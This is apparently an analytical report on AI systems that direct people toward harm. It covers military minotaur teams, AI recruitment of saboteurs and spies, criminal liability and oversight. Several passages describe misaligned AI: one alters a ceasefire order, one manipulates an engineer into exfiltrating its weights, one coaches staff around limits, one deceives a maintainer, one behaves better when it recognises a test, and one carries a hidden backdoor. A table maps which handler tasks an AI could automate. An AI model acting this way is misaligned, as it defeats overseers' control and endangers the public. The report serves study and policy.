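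Sparrow and Henschke suggest that governments consider a legal ban on minotaur teams, at least in some roles, but doubt whether one is feasible. International talks have concentrated on autonomous weapons instead. In November 2026 more than 120 countries met in Geneva and failed to agree on binding rules for these weapons. They gave themselves two more years to draft proposals that could still end up voluntary, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). A treaty that required a human to fire every weapon might even encourage minotaur teams, because an army could comply by having a soldier fire on a machine's orders.

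### From a lawful team to a catastrophe

A minotaur team poses little danger to humanity when an AI allocates targets for one artillery unit and a human commander has chosen the mission, can see what the system is doing, and can stop it. A bad recommendation could still kill many people, but the rest of the army would be unaffected. The risk becomes catastrophic as the AI directs more of the force and people lose the ability to stop it, both of which can happen without breaking a law.

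The number of units that share one AI system matters because their mistakes will not be independent. Suppose 100 battalions each have a 1% chance of receiving a disastrous order on a given day. If each has its own staff, about one battalion receives such an order on an average day, and the other 99 can respond. If all 100 follow copies of the same AI, and the copies fail together, there is a 1% chance each day that every battalion receives one. The average number of failures is the same, but when the shared AI fails, nobody is left to contain the damage. Nichols raises the same problem about agents built from one set of weights, and mentions an experiment in which Anthropic trained hidden behaviour into a model and the behaviour survived safety training.

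Besides formal authority, an officer who wants to stop the AI needs accurate information from outside the system, enough practice to plan without it, and an independent way to reach the troops. Suppose a president orders a ceasefire, and the AI that planned the offensive has to deliver her order to every brigade. A misaligned system could delay or change the message. She still commands the army if she can also reach the brigades by radio and their officers will believe her over the orders on their screens.

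Who can switch the system off also matters. The June memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable the AI systems that troops depend on. This protects soldiers from losing a tool in battle and makes it harder for an executive to control an army through the company's software. But if a system turned out to be dangerous, its developer could not shut it down, so the military would have to notice the problem and act.

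A catastrophe could happen without a misaligned AI. Kahn warns that excessive trust in automated systems could lead to accidental escalation between states. If two nuclear powers both relied on AI to interpret each other's movements, one system could misclassify an exercise as an attack and recommend a response. The other side's system would then correctly report that response as hostile. Officers on both sides might approve each step because delaying seemed more dangerous than agreeing.

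Unlike drones, soldiers in a minotaur force could still refuse an order. But they would have to recognise that the order was wrong, and much of what they knew about the war would come from the AI that gave it.

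## How does AI recruitment of people change defence and intelligence work?

Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, European governments have blamed Russian intelligence for a series of fires, parcel bombs and acts of vandalism. Most of the people who carried them out were not spies. Many answered a message online, did one or two jobs for money, and never met the handler who set their tasks and arranged their pay. The known handlers were human, but much of their work was sending messages and small payments, which an AI agent can already do.

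### Saboteurs hired by message

*More of the Same. Russia's Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026), from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, counts 151 incidents between February 2022 and February 2026 and identifies 172 people who took part. About 95% of them had no formal link to Russian intelligence, and nearly all wanted the money, including most of those who supported the Kremlin.

Other counts vary with how much proof they require. According to the European Broadcasting Union, the Czech foreign minister spoke of 500 suspicious incidents in 2024, 100 of them attributed to Russia. German authorities recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025, more than twice ICCT's total for all of Europe over four years, but they rarely found out who was responsible. The trend is upwards, and The Insider's *Russian acts of sabotage in Europe up 16% over the past year* (2026) takes its figure from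 a study that runs to September 2026.

Russia turned to hired strangers partly because European governments had expelled about half of its intelligence officers working under diplomatic cover. Russian officers carried out 64% of incidents themselves before 2022 but have carried out fewer than one in ten since 2024, according to the risk firm Dragonfly, cited in *Russian sabotage & cyber attacks hit all time high* (Cole, 2026).

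*Responding to Russian Sabotage Financing*, a paper by the British defence think tank RUSI, draws on a workshop whose participants had contacted recruiters undercover on Telegram. The recruiters asked only for a copy of a passport or a few personal details, checked nothing, and sent a list of tasks to choose from. Graffiti might earn a recruit a few dollars, putting up a hidden camera $400, and a murder as much as $10,000. Ukrainians were often offered about a tenth of what recruits in western Europe could expect. Some recruits never received the money. An 18-year-old who set fire to an IKEA shop in Vilnius expected €10,000 and received a used car instead.

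The failure rate depends on whether it includes failed recruitment attempts. According to DW, the authorities foiled 21 (19%) of the first 110 incidents in ICCT's data, but that figure covers only plots that got far enough for somebody to notice them. The head of an Estonian security institute, quoted in OCCRP's *‘Make a Molotov Cocktail’*, calls recruitment over social media "trash fishing" because so few attempts succeed, though each costs almost nothing. Neither ICCT nor RUSI gives an arrest rate, which would be hard to calculate without knowing how many saboteurs were never identified.

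Even recruits who do the job may not follow instructions. Dylan Earl, who recruited four other men to burn down a London warehouse connected to a Ukrainian company, was supposed to earn £9,000. His handlers paid him less because he had not waited for their final confirmation, according to The Moscow Times (2026).

Officials and researchers often call Russia's low-level recruits in Europe "disposable agents", which is partly misleading. *Mapping Russia's covert low-level agent networks in Europe* (Schuurman, 2026) studied 145 of them and found that more than a third had taken part in several operations. *Dismissing Russian Agents as 'Disposable' Misses How Espionage Works* (The Moscow Times, 2026) argues that the term also draws attention away from recruits who haven't been caught and are moving on to harder tasks. According to ICCT, handlers often start recruits on small, simple jobs, then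 give them more serious work for higher pay. An AI could do the same, and each small job would show it who turns up and follows instructions.

### Which parts of the handler's job could an AI do?

| Job | What an AI could do | What still needs a person or a state |
|---|---|---|
| First contact | Post advertisements and answer replies in many languages at any hour | An old friend or former commander, for recruits who would not trust a stranger |
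| Choosing targets | Search maps, company records and news | A decision about which risks a government will accept |
| Giving tasks and paying | Send instructions and cryptocurrency | Brokers and exchange desks that turn cryptocurrency into cash |
| Checking results | Compare photographs with news reports | Somebody on the spot, if the photographs may be fake |
| Equipment and training | Order ordinary supplies | People to make and carry dangerous devices, and to train recruits in person |
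| Protection afterwards | Suggest a way out | A country that will let the saboteur in |

Recruiters may already automate much of their first contact with people. UNN's *Russia recruits agents in the EU via Telegram, WhatsApp, and Discord* reports a claim by Ukrainian military intelligence that Russian recruiters have posted more than 20 million disguised job advertisements since the beginning of 2026. Ukraine is a party to the war, and the figure is hard to check. Even over a full year, it would mean about 55,000 advertisements a day, which is too many to type by hand, but ordinary bulk-posting software could manage it without AI.

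Checking the results of sabotage is difficult. OCCRP found that a Telegram channel had shown footage of sabotage in Romania that never took place. After an attempted arson attack in Lithuania in 2024, the network behind it sent a Cuban man to inspect the damage. An AI could also hire an inspector, but it would need a way to know whether the inspector was telling the truth.

An AI that works for a state has the advantage in the last two rows of the table. ICCT describes 11 Serbians who had reportedly trained in Serbia for provocations in France and Germany, and saboteurs who blew up a Polish railway line and returned at once to Belarus. It also reports that some criminals suddenly disappeared from Russia's wanted lists and turned up in Europe as saboteurs. A misaligned AI acting alone could not offer recruits refuge across a border or a clean criminal record. It could still hire people for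 photographs, deliveries, graffiti and perhaps simple arson, which make up much of what Russia's recruits do.

### Digital case officers

Recruiting a spy takes much more skill than hiring an arsonist. A case officer, the intelligence officer who recruits and runs secret sources, may spend months winning over one official and years keeping that official safe. SCSP's *The Digital Case Officer*, a 2025 paper by the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, argues that AI could help at every stage:

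1. Finding: the AI searches large amounts of data for people who have access to secrets and a possible reason to share them.
2. Assessing: it builds a psychological profile from what each person has done and written online.
3. Approaching: it gets to know the person through an invented identity, perhaps over a long period, and then makes an offer that appeals to his or her particular grievances. One system could conduct hundreds of these conversations at once.
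4. Handling: it advises the new source on how to avoid detection.

SCSP illustrates the process with a story, written by a language model, about an American case officer in 2028. Her AI system, MARA, identifies a foreign government researcher who has anonymously posted doubts about his country's research ethics and seems frustrated and withdrawn. The officer authorises contact. MARA poses as a fellow specialist on a technical message board, and within about a week the researcher offers a secure way to keep in touch. The officer then takes over and meets him, posing as a corporate recruiter, while MARA prompts her through a wearable device. When his phone connects to a suspicious network, MARA recommends a short delay, and the officer agrees.

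SCSP wants an accountable person to make the final decision on whether to recruit someone, what to ask of a source, and whether to take a serious risk. The officer in the story makes these decisions, but she knows the researcher mostly through MARA's profile of him. She comes closest to overruling the system when she delays contacting one of his colleagues. A commander who approves AI-selected targets has much the same problem.

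The paper is also inconsistent about trust. Its summary predicts that AI will build "rapport and trust" with possible recruits, but a later passage says an algorithm cannot create the trust needed to make someone betray their country. People have fallen in love with chatbots, which makes the later claim doubtful, but nobody has shown that such a bond would survive a request to commit treason.

Intelligence services have started by using AI in the earlier stages of recruitment. According to Intelligence Online's *Comment l'IA peut aider le renseignement européen à recruter des taupes* (2026) ("How AI can help European intelligence recruit moles"), several European services are testing an AI tool that picks out possible recruits using data from Moscow's Bauman university, which trains Russian military intelligence officers. In Ukraine, the security service says Russian agents used AI to create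 pictures of nonexistent women and opened dating accounts in their names. UA.News' *The SBU exposed a soldier in Donetsk Oblast who had been recruited* reports that a soldier then gave away his own side's positions for the promise of a date. AI made the pictures, but the report attributes the approach to Russian intelligence services. There is no well-documented public case of an AI taking a source through all four stages by itself.

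### Will human spies still matter?

Thomas Mulligan, a RAND researcher and former CIA case officer, expects AI to make intelligence from human sources more important. He gives three largely independent reasons in *Espionage in Our AI Future* (Mulligan, 2026), an article in the CIA's journal. AI will make technical spying cheap enough for many countries to do well, so a human source will give a country an advantage over the others. It will also produce many convincing fakes, which a source with a long record of reliability can help to expose. And it may make electronic messages less secure, which would bring back methods such as the dead drop, in which one person leaves an object somewhere for another to collect.

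Mulligan doesn't think officers will have an easy time, because cameras, drones and pattern-recognition software could notice an officer who puts a paper cup down too carefully because it has a memory card glued inside. Security services can't investigate every dropped cup, but they can investigate the ones that known spies drop, so an officer with good cover becomes more valuable. In a footnote, Mulligan suggests that an AI working for a security service could respond by advertising a small fee for somebody nearby to inspect the rubbish or take a photograph, in which case the AI would be using human instruments to catch spies.

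Mulligan makes a stronger case for needing human sources than for needing human recruiters. An official who knows what her president intends to do is valuable whether a person or a machine recruited her. Even a dead drop only requires someone to be there in person, and a tasker unknown to the security service might attract less attention than an officer. The better reason to keep human officers is that they can judge a source in person. Mulligan warns that dishonest sources could use AI to invent plausible reports, and an AI handling hundreds of sources remotely might pay for many of these fabrications.

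For most of this part of his argument, Mulligan assumes that AI does not exterminate or subjugate humanity. The assumption is sensible for an article about careers in espionage, but it means his reassurance does not cover an AI that recruits people for itself.

### Could AI agents recruit extremists?

Recruitment is labour-intensive for extremist groups, as it is for intelligence services, because winning over one person can take weeks of private conversation. Kenneth Yeo Yaoren, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, gives the example of Muhammad Wanndy, a Malaysian member of Islamic State who built a following on Facebook and Telegram through personal charm and claims to religious authority. In *When AI Agents Recruit*, published by the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS), Yeo (2026) warns that "agentic proselytisers" could do this work on a large scale. They would find vulnerable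 people, contact them through invented identities, and keep talking to them until they were ready to join a private group.

Much of Yeo's article describes past events. Islamic State has used AI-generated newsreaders to broadcast in several languages, and far-right extremists have made hateful memes with AI. A media outlet that supports Islamic State also appears to have used AI to translate an announcement in 2023. In the case of Jaswant Singh Chail, and in another involving two teenagers in Singapore, chatbots seem to have strengthened extreme beliefs that the users already held. But Yeo finds no evidence that any organisation has used chatbots to radicalise people.

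The agentic proselytiser is a forecast. The paper's introduction describes its use by lone extremists as no longer merely theoretical, but the conclusion is more cautious, saying that AI agents would still need to make believable first contact with strangers and to create and run fake accounts by themselves. Part of this has already happened outside extremism, when an agent in AISI's July 2026 test used invented identities to pressure a real software maintainer, who refused. Keeping a recruit's trust for months would be much harder.

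### Who ordered the attack?

Investigators already struggle to trace a hired saboteur's work back to whoever ordered it. If AI systems also recruited saboteurs, investigators would have another kind of suspect to consider. A man who burns down a warehouse might have taken instructions from a state, a criminal group or a misaligned AI, and in all three cases his phone could hold the same kind of evidence, such as messages from an anonymous account and a record of a cryptocurrency payment.

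Suppose investigators initially think there is a 90% chance that a hostile state ordered the fire, a 9% chance that a criminal group did and a 1% chance that an AI did. If all three were equally likely to leave the traces found on the phone, those traces should not change the probabilities. The investigators would still suspect the state, however many similar phones they examined.

Blaming the wrong party for an attack could be dangerous. After the railway explosion in November 2025, Poland's government publicly blamed Russian intelligence within days, closed the last Russian consulate in the country and sent thousands of soldiers to guard infrastructure. If an AI arranged a similar attack, a quick response might punish a government that had nothing to do with it and leave the AI free to try again. States could also blame their own operations on an AI that had escaped control.

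Recruits may be wrong about whom they are working for. ICCT describes Russian-backed Telegram channels that posed as British right-wing extremists and offered £2,500 for burning a police vehicle. In another case, Russian handlers who wanted a particular house attacked falsely told a white supremacist group that people of colour lived there. An AI could tell each recruit whatever story they were most likely to believe, so even an honest confession might lead investigators to the wrong culprit.

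Investigators would still have some useful evidence. Schuurman finds that Russian networks are hierarchical and compartmentalised, but careless Russian officers have sometimes left direct links to the people they hired. In one case that RUSI describes, three saboteurs each received about $1,000 from the same cryptocurrency wallet. An AI might make similar mistakes, and the company that runs it might have records of its activity.

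Over a long series of attacks, the choice of targets could also help investigators work out who is responsible. ICCT finds that Russia's targeting follows a country's support for Ukraine more closely than any other factor. An AI seeking computing power would presumably have other priorities, unless it was trying to make its attacks look Russian.

### Punishment may not reach the recruiter

Deterrence depends on making people expect an attack to do them more harm than good. It works badly even against human helpers. RUSI reports that courts often convict recruits only of ordinary arson or vandalism, with penalties too small to discourage others. Longer sentences might deter people who know what they are taking part in, but not a teenager who believes he is photographing a depot for a delivery firm.

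A handler loses little when a helper goes to prison, since another applicant can take over. Russia has accepted such losses for years. But a government also has diplomats, trade and armed forces, which its opponents can threaten. An AI acting alone has none of these. It may value staying switched on, as Bengio and colleagues expect, but threatening to switch it off works only if people can find every copy.

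Making attacks fail would affect an AI more reliably than threatening to punish it. Suppose each attempt costs $2,000 and one in ten succeeds, so a successful attack costs $20,000 on average. If better guards and payment checks cut the success rate to one in twenty, that cost would double to $40,000, whether or not the attacker feared punishment. This would discourage an attacker with a small budget, although RUSI warns that failed attacks can also serve a purpose by spreading fear and tying up the police.

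### When an employee's recruiter is not a person

Organisations that hold secrets try to guard against insiders, meaning staff who misuse their access. In June 2026 the intelligence agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that Chinese military intelligence was using job sites to look for people with access to sensitive information. AGC News' *IA e spionaggio* ("AI and espionage") reports that its recruiters had moved from contacting people directly to posting advertisements and sorting the CVs they received. Language models are well suited to sorting CVs, though the warning concerned human recruiters.

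Technology companies are also targets. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект спростив шпигунство за керівниками технологічних компаній* (2026) ("AI has made spying on technology executives easier") relays security specialists' advice to watch for a new acquaintance who asks too much about work, keeps turning up at the same events, wants to keep the friendship quiet, or makes increasingly serious requests. An AI recruiter would not turn up at events, but the other warning signs would still apply. Staff would probably be safer if their training emphasised what a contact asks for rather than who the contact seems to be.

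More unusually, the recruiter may be an AI that the employer itself installed. In the Atlas simulation, an office assistant that could not post in a channel coached a junior researcher to do it. A rule requiring staff to report suspicious outsiders would not cover such a conversation, because employees are supposed to talk to the assistant every day. However, the employer could read the assistant's messages, while it would normally have no access to a companion app on an employee's own phone.

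AI companies may be especially vulnerable. Mulligan notes that many people who work on AI have mixed feelings about it, and he suggests that case officers could appeal to their fear that it threatens human survival. A misaligned AI could use the same fear by telling a worried engineer that the only way to have a model's dangers investigated was to copy its weights to an outside laboratory. The engineer would then help the system escape while trying to make it safer.

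Liber (2026), in *Selected Aspects of Intelligence Services’ Recruitment of Sources in Online Environments*, considers awareness among likely targets the main defence against online recruitment. But AI may widen the range of likely targets. In *A spy's guide to fighting AI-driven propaganda and disinformation*, former CIA officer Anthony Vinci compares AI influence agents to a case officer who tries to persuade everybody, whereas the KGB concentrated on powerful individuals. If each conversation costs a few pence, it becomes worth approaching the cleaner and the receptionist as well as the chief engineer.

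### Cheaper, or different in kind?

A sceptic could reasonably say that AI only makes old methods cheaper. Spies used false identities, romantic traps and unwitting couriers long before computers existed, and Russia built up its sabotage campaign with human handlers. In the documented cases, AI has made pictures and profiles for people who were already recruiting. The specialists quoted by InternetUA still regard emotional attachment as the main source of influence. A shortage of handlers may not be the main limit either, because a better chatbot would not make unreliable recruits reliable. The Week's *The secret lives of Russian saboteurs* quotes Richard Moore, then head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, describing the criminals Russia hires as "not reliable".

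But a large enough fall in the cost of each recruitment attempt can produce many more recruits. If one conversation in 500 produces a willing saboteur, a handler who can manage 20 conversations a month would find one about every two years, while a system that can manage 500 would find one every month. *Quantity Has a Quality All of Its Own* (2025), from the American research organisation CNA, describes a similar pattern in Russia's current methods, in which large numbers of unskilled operations fail more often but can still cause widespread damage and fear.

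Cheaper recruitment would produce more attacks of a familiar kind, but a government could achieve the same increase by hiring more handlers. The threat would differ in kind if the AI did something no human staff had done or could do. Strong evidence of this would be records showing that an AI had chosen the aim as well as the recruits, or a case in which one system kept dozens of helpers working on connected tasks for months and revised the plan as they failed or quit. The clearest sign would be a campaign in which recruitment and changes of plan continued after police had arrested every human organiser, although investigators would first have to be sure they had found them all.

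## Who is legally responsible when an AI directs people to do harm?

A person who uses AI agents to commit a crime through hired strangers is guilty under ordinary criminal law. Cases in which no human intended the crime are more difficult. Criminal law may then have nobody to convict, although a victim can often still sue a company. Krook's April 2026 study analyzes these cases, mostly under English law.

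### Why the usual rules fail

In English law, someone who plans or encourages a crime can be guilty of it as if he had committed it himself. The prosecution has to prove that he intentionally assisted or encouraged the person who committed it. Very little encouragement is enough. Krook cites *Giannetto* (1997), in which the Court of Appeal thought that saying "oh goody" on hearing of a plan to kill one's wife would be enough. By that standard, a human friend who had sent Jaswant Singh Chail the messages his chatbot sent would probably have been guilty.

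An AI can encourage someone to do harm, but the law does not recognise it as having a mind capable of guilty intent. It is not a legal person, so nobody can put it on trial.

The person who carries out the act may not be guilty either. In the sixteenth-century case of *Saunders and Archer*, a man gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she handed it to their child, who died. She was an innocent agent, and the court convicted her husband of murder. In *Cogan and Leak* (1976), Leak led his drunken friend Cogan to believe that Leak's wife consented to sex with Cogan when she did not. A jury convicted Cogan, but the Court of Appeal quashed his conviction and upheld Leak's. Krook writes incorrectly that Cogan was never charged. In both cases, a guilty man could still be punished after the innocent agent went free. If an AI does the deceiving and no human told it to, there may be no guilty person to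 punish.

A tasker hired by an AI can still be guilty of a crime. Under *Johnson v Youden* (1950), a helper is guilty only if he knows the "essential matters" that make up the offence, but he need not know that they are illegal. Deliberately asking no questions can also count against him.

### Gaps and many hands

In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias coined the term "responsibility gap" to describe harm that no person or organisation can fairly be held responsible for. Manufacturers are normally responsible for defects in their products, but a machine that learns can act in ways its maker could not foresee or control. Matthias thought society would have to ban such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do.

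The problem of "many hands", a concept from business ethics, arises when so many people contribute to a bad outcome that no individual is clearly to blame. AI agents could make it much worse. Jordi Weinstock, quoted in Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, describes an agent that spreads one task across thousands of subagents, making it hard for humans to reconstruct who decided what.

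### Three scenarios

The table gives the position of each person in Krook's three main scenarios, on his reading of the law.

| Scenario | User | Tasker | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent exceeds a lawful instruction | Not guilty, for lack of intent | Guilty only with knowledge of the crime | Not guilty, because the crime was unforeseen |
| The user is anonymous | Out of reach, with unknown intent | Guilty only with knowledge of the crime | Unlikely to be liable |
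| A user sets several agents on a crime, and they hire people | Guilty if he or she intended it | Guilty only with knowledge, which may cover one branch of the plan | Very unlikely to be liable |

In an example of the first scenario, a user told an agent to make lots of money, and it set up a pyramid scheme. The user is innocent when she discovers the scheme, but not if she understands it and keeps it running. Civil law has a similar rule called ratification, under which a principal who knowingly accepts the benefits of an unauthorised act may be treated as having authorised it, according to Mondaq's *Agentic AI Part II*. Some of the taskers are also at greater legal risk than the table suggests. Whoever booked the hall probably knew nothing, but the people who ran the meetings could see where the money came from, so a court might convict a few of them even though they were minor helpers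 and no human devised the fraud.

In the second scenario, the user might hide behind a shell company or run an open-source model that needs no account. Without the user's instructions, investigators cannot tell whether the agent was following them or acting on its own, so it is hard to show that the developer was careless. The tasker is the only person the police can find, and Krook warns that they will have a strong incentive to hold him responsible. His messages may also be the best evidence of what the user wanted. But this is partly a problem of detection, because an anonymous user who ordered the crime is as guilty as one who can be identified.

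In the third scenario, the user's liability is easy to establish if the user intended the crime that took place. It is harder to establish if the agents commit a different one. Krook says users would be liable for a further crime they foresaw as possible, and relies on a 1984 decision, *Chan Wing-siu*. But in *Jogee* (2016) the UK Supreme Court held that this rule was a mistake. Foresight is now only evidence from which a jury may infer intent, which makes it harder to convict a user whose agents commit a further crime. The developer can say that nobody could predict how agents from several companies would interact.

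Krook also overstates the protection helpers have when he says they mostly escape liability if the planned crime never happens. Under the Serious Crime Act 2007, intentionally assisting or encouraging a crime is an offence in England even if nobody goes on to commit that crime. A tasker who knowingly rented the van for a bank robbery would therefore be guilty of this offence even if the robbery never took place.

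Krook considers four parties in each of five scenarios and finds clear liability in one of the 20 outcomes, possible liability in ten and none in nine. These totals overstate the responsibility gap. Five of the nine findings of no liability concern the AI agent, which can never be liable, and a scenario has a gap only if none of the four parties is liable.

### Krook's proposals

Krook would change the law for everyone in the chain:

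- Users and taskers would face strict liability for commonly known risks. Strict liability applies regardless of intent or care. One model is the Animals Act 1971, under which the keeper of a dangerous animal pays for the damage it does.
- Knowingly bypassing an AI model's safeguards would become an offence based on intent. He accepts that such a law could also burden researchers who break safeguards to test them.
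- Courts would judge a developer's state of mind by its systems, policies and practices, an approach from Australian law known as "systems intentionality". A company that released an agent after hardly any testing could be reckless even if none of its executives wanted a crime.
- Developers would also be strictly liable for harm to society as a whole, much as chemical firms are for poisoning a river.

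The first proposal could punish the people whom innocent agency protects. Suppose an AI agent pays a courier £20 to deliver a sealed parcel, and the parcel contains a device that wrecks a water-treatment plant. Even if people know by then that AI agents sometimes hire humans for crimes, the courier can't see inside the parcel and may have no way of learning that his client is a machine. Strict liability would not make him more careful, because he had no useful precaution to take. It might only persuade honest couriers to stop accepting such jobs.

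A better rule for taskers would be a duty of reasonable care, which Krook himself suggests they may come to owe. Someone who accepted a suspiciously large money transfer without checking would then be negligent. A man who lends his bank account to a stranger would be liable under this rule, but the courier would not. Strict liability is easier to defend for users, who choose to run the agent and can limit its budget, though even a careful user may not know that a particular agent is dangerous.

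### Can a developer foresee the crime?

A developer cannot foresee which courier its agent will hire or when, but negligence law doesn't usually require it to. *New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI*, in The Brighter Side of News, summarises Martin Hilbert's argument that being unable to predict every output does not excuse a developer from known kinds of failure. In AISI's July 2026 test, an agent tried to deceive a real software maintainer into helping it, so a developer would now find it hard to claim that it could not have imagined this kind of failure.

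Some scholars express negligence as a formula. A defendant is negligent if P × L > B, where P is the probability of harm, L is the size of the loss and B is usually the cost of the precaution that would have prevented it. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance each year of organising a crime that does £500 million of damage, and the developer could prevent this by paying £2 million a year for a person to approve every hire. The expected loss is £5 million a year, so leaving out the approval step is negligent, whichever crime the agent commits.

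In applying the formula, the court should compare the risk with the burden of taking the missing precaution. Krook instead compares the risk with the usefulness of AI, and expects developers to argue that a possible cure for cancer outweighs almost any risk. But the cure does not depend on letting agents hire people unsupervised.

Showing that a developer committed a crime is much harder. Ryan Calo, co-director of the UW Tech Policy Lab, says a company would have to be at least reckless, by which he means "substantially certain" that the crime would occur. His definition is stricter than the usual one, which requires only that a defendant knowingly took an unreasonable risk. Calo expects foreseeability to be easier to prove now that such incidents have begun to happen.

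Damages are also a weak deterrent against catastrophe. A company worth £100 billion can lose no more than that, even if its agent causes a hundred times as much damage, and there may be no court left to hear the claim.

### The case that existing law is enough

Many lawyers doubt that AI creates much of a gap in legal responsibility. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) points out that the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it. On that view, a company cannot shift blame to its software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own wrong answer.

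The law professor Daniel Gervais and John Nay of Stanford argue, according to Mondaq's *When Your AI Agent Acts On Its Own*, that courts have always inferred intent from conduct and already attribute intent to corporations, which have no minds. A court could likewise infer intent from an AI's conduct and hold a person or company responsible, without making the AI a legal person. Gervais and Nay suggest considering how far the system departed from its instructions, how persistently it pursued its goal, whether its design encouraged people to rely on it, how hard its behaviour is to explain, and where its owner used it. For example, an agent that kept advertising a dangerous job after ten people had refused it would show strong persistence.

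MacCarthy (2025), in *AI Companies Should be Liable for the Illegal Conduct of AI Chatbots*, argues that a company should be liable for its chatbot's advice whenever a human who gave the same advice would be.

This view is more persuasive about compensation than about punishment. Judges routinely order companies to pay for harm that nobody intended, but sending an executive to prison for an intention that no human had is much harder to justify. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing in September 2026 that current law struggles with hacking by AI agents when no human intended it (葉, 2026, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* ["US senators promote AI agent liability bill to prevent malicious automated attacks"]).

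Criminal law does not always require intent. English courts can convict a person of manslaughter if their gross negligence causes a death. A user who ignored repeated warnings that their AI agent was arranging something dangerous could face that charge if people died.

### Commanders

Armies have their own rule, called command responsibility. Under the Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, military commanders are liable for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps. "Should have known" is a lower standard than intent, so the rule seems well suited to commanders who trust an AI too much.

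Command responsibility requires that subordinates committed a crime. Suppose an AI planner mislabels a hospital as a barracks, a captain approves the target, and a gun crew fires. If the crew believed the label, they may have committed no war crime for the captain to answer for. The AI doesn't count as a guilty subordinate either, because the International Criminal Court can try only human beings.

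The captain would be guilty if she knew the building was a hospital, because the statute also covers committing a crime through another person, whether or not that person is guilty. If she had merely stopped checking the planner's work, her army could discipline her for neglecting her duty, but she would be much less likely to be convicted of a war crime.

### Should the law punish the AI?

One argument for holding an AI system responsible is that the law already treats companies as persons that can sign contracts and pay fines, even though this is a legal fiction. Krook discusses a proposal by Arbel, Salib and Goldstein for an "algorithmic corporation", which would group all of a user's AI agents into one legal body with its own money. Victims could sue this body even if the agents had copied themselves or vanished, and a large enough fine would bankrupt the whole group.

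Krook thinks it would be impractical to punish AI agents. If a court banned one copy of a model, the user could open a new chat. Banning the whole model would punish millions of copies that had done nothing. He also compares AI systems to psychopaths, who promise to reform but feel no guilt. That is his weakest objection, because companies don't feel guilt either and fines still affect what they do.

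Fines deter companies because the people who run them want to keep the money. An AI agent that needed money for its plans might also try to avoid fines, but a misaligned one about to seize power would have no reason to. If a user gave his algorithmic corporation £100 and let it do £1 million of damage, the victims could be left with almost nothing unless the law required the corporation to hold insurance or made him pay the rest.

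### New laws and court decisions

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in a civil case that the AI caused the harm autonomously, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee and Digital Policy Alert. The victim must still prove the rest of the case, and a developer may still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that somebody else, such as a tasker, was partly to blame. A Texas law that took effect on the same day focuses on intentional misconduct, according to JD Supra's *California Eliminates the "Autonomous AI" Defense*, so it would do little about an agent that acted against everyone's wishes.

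The GUARD Act, which a US Senate committee passed unanimously in April 2026, would create criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots solicit minors to commit self-harm or violence, according to Senator Josh Hawley's office. In September, Florida's attorney general proposed criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots take part in crimes. FOX 13 News' *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes* reports that the penalties could include fines, payments to victims and suspension of the business. The proposal was at an early stage. The attorney general was also criminally investigating OpenAI, including what its executives knew and intended.

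Courts have decided little so far. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida allowed product liability claims against a chatbot company to proceed. In August 2026, an appeals court found that Amazon was unlikely to win its claim that Perplexity's AI agents had broken federal hacking law by covertly entering customers' accounts. But those agents were acting for human users. *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, in the Indian Express, cites law firms as saying that no court has yet decided how to establish intent when a program breaks in without a human directing it.

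The AI Agent Accountability Act, which Senators Hawley and Chris Murphy announced on 1 October 2026, would set out who is liable when an AI agent hacks. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, operators would be liable if they knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused damage. Developers would face criminal and civil liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions. The test for operators is puzzling if it depends on whether the agent was reckless, since recklessness is a state of mind. The bill also covers only computer crime, so it could apply to the developer of an agent that shut down a hospital by hacking its network, but not to the developer of an agent that paid a stranger to cut the hospital's power cable.

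## What oversight has been proposed, and would it work?

Oversight can intervene between an AI agent and its human helpers at several points before harm occurs, whereas legal responsibility mostly matters afterwards. In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an early OpenAI white paper, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues describe a hypothetical agent that is told to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake and buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The model's developer could have made it more reliable, the company that built the agent could have required approval for purchases, the user could have kept control of the money, and the airline could have insisted on a human's consent. Because each can blame the others, Shavit and colleagues want at least one person or organisation to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm. When an agent acts through people, the marketplace, the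 payment service and the helpers' workplaces can also intervene.

### The developer

A developer can test a model for manipulation before releasing it, measuring both how well it persuades people and whether it tries to without being told to. A safety framework can then set a threshold above which the company promises to add safeguards or withhold the model. Companies disagree about whether manipulation needs its own threshold. Google DeepMind added one to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks its Preparedness Framework tracks.

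The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models lists harmful manipulation among the risks that signatories must assess. Signatories promise to withhold or withdraw a model if its risks are unacceptable. But each company decides for itself whether its model's risks are unacceptable, as Perez (2026) points out in *The Law of Stop*, a study of the law on halting AI systems.

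These thresholds mainly protect people whom an AI would have to persuade or deceive. They do little for an unwitting courier, because an advertisement for a £20 delivery doesn't need to be persuasive. A better test for recruitment would give a model a simulated marketplace and a goal it could not reach with software alone, then record how often it hired people and what it told them. This would cost much less than an experiment on thousands of real people. But a model might recognise the test and behave better than it would in real use, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to have done in the blackmail scenario.

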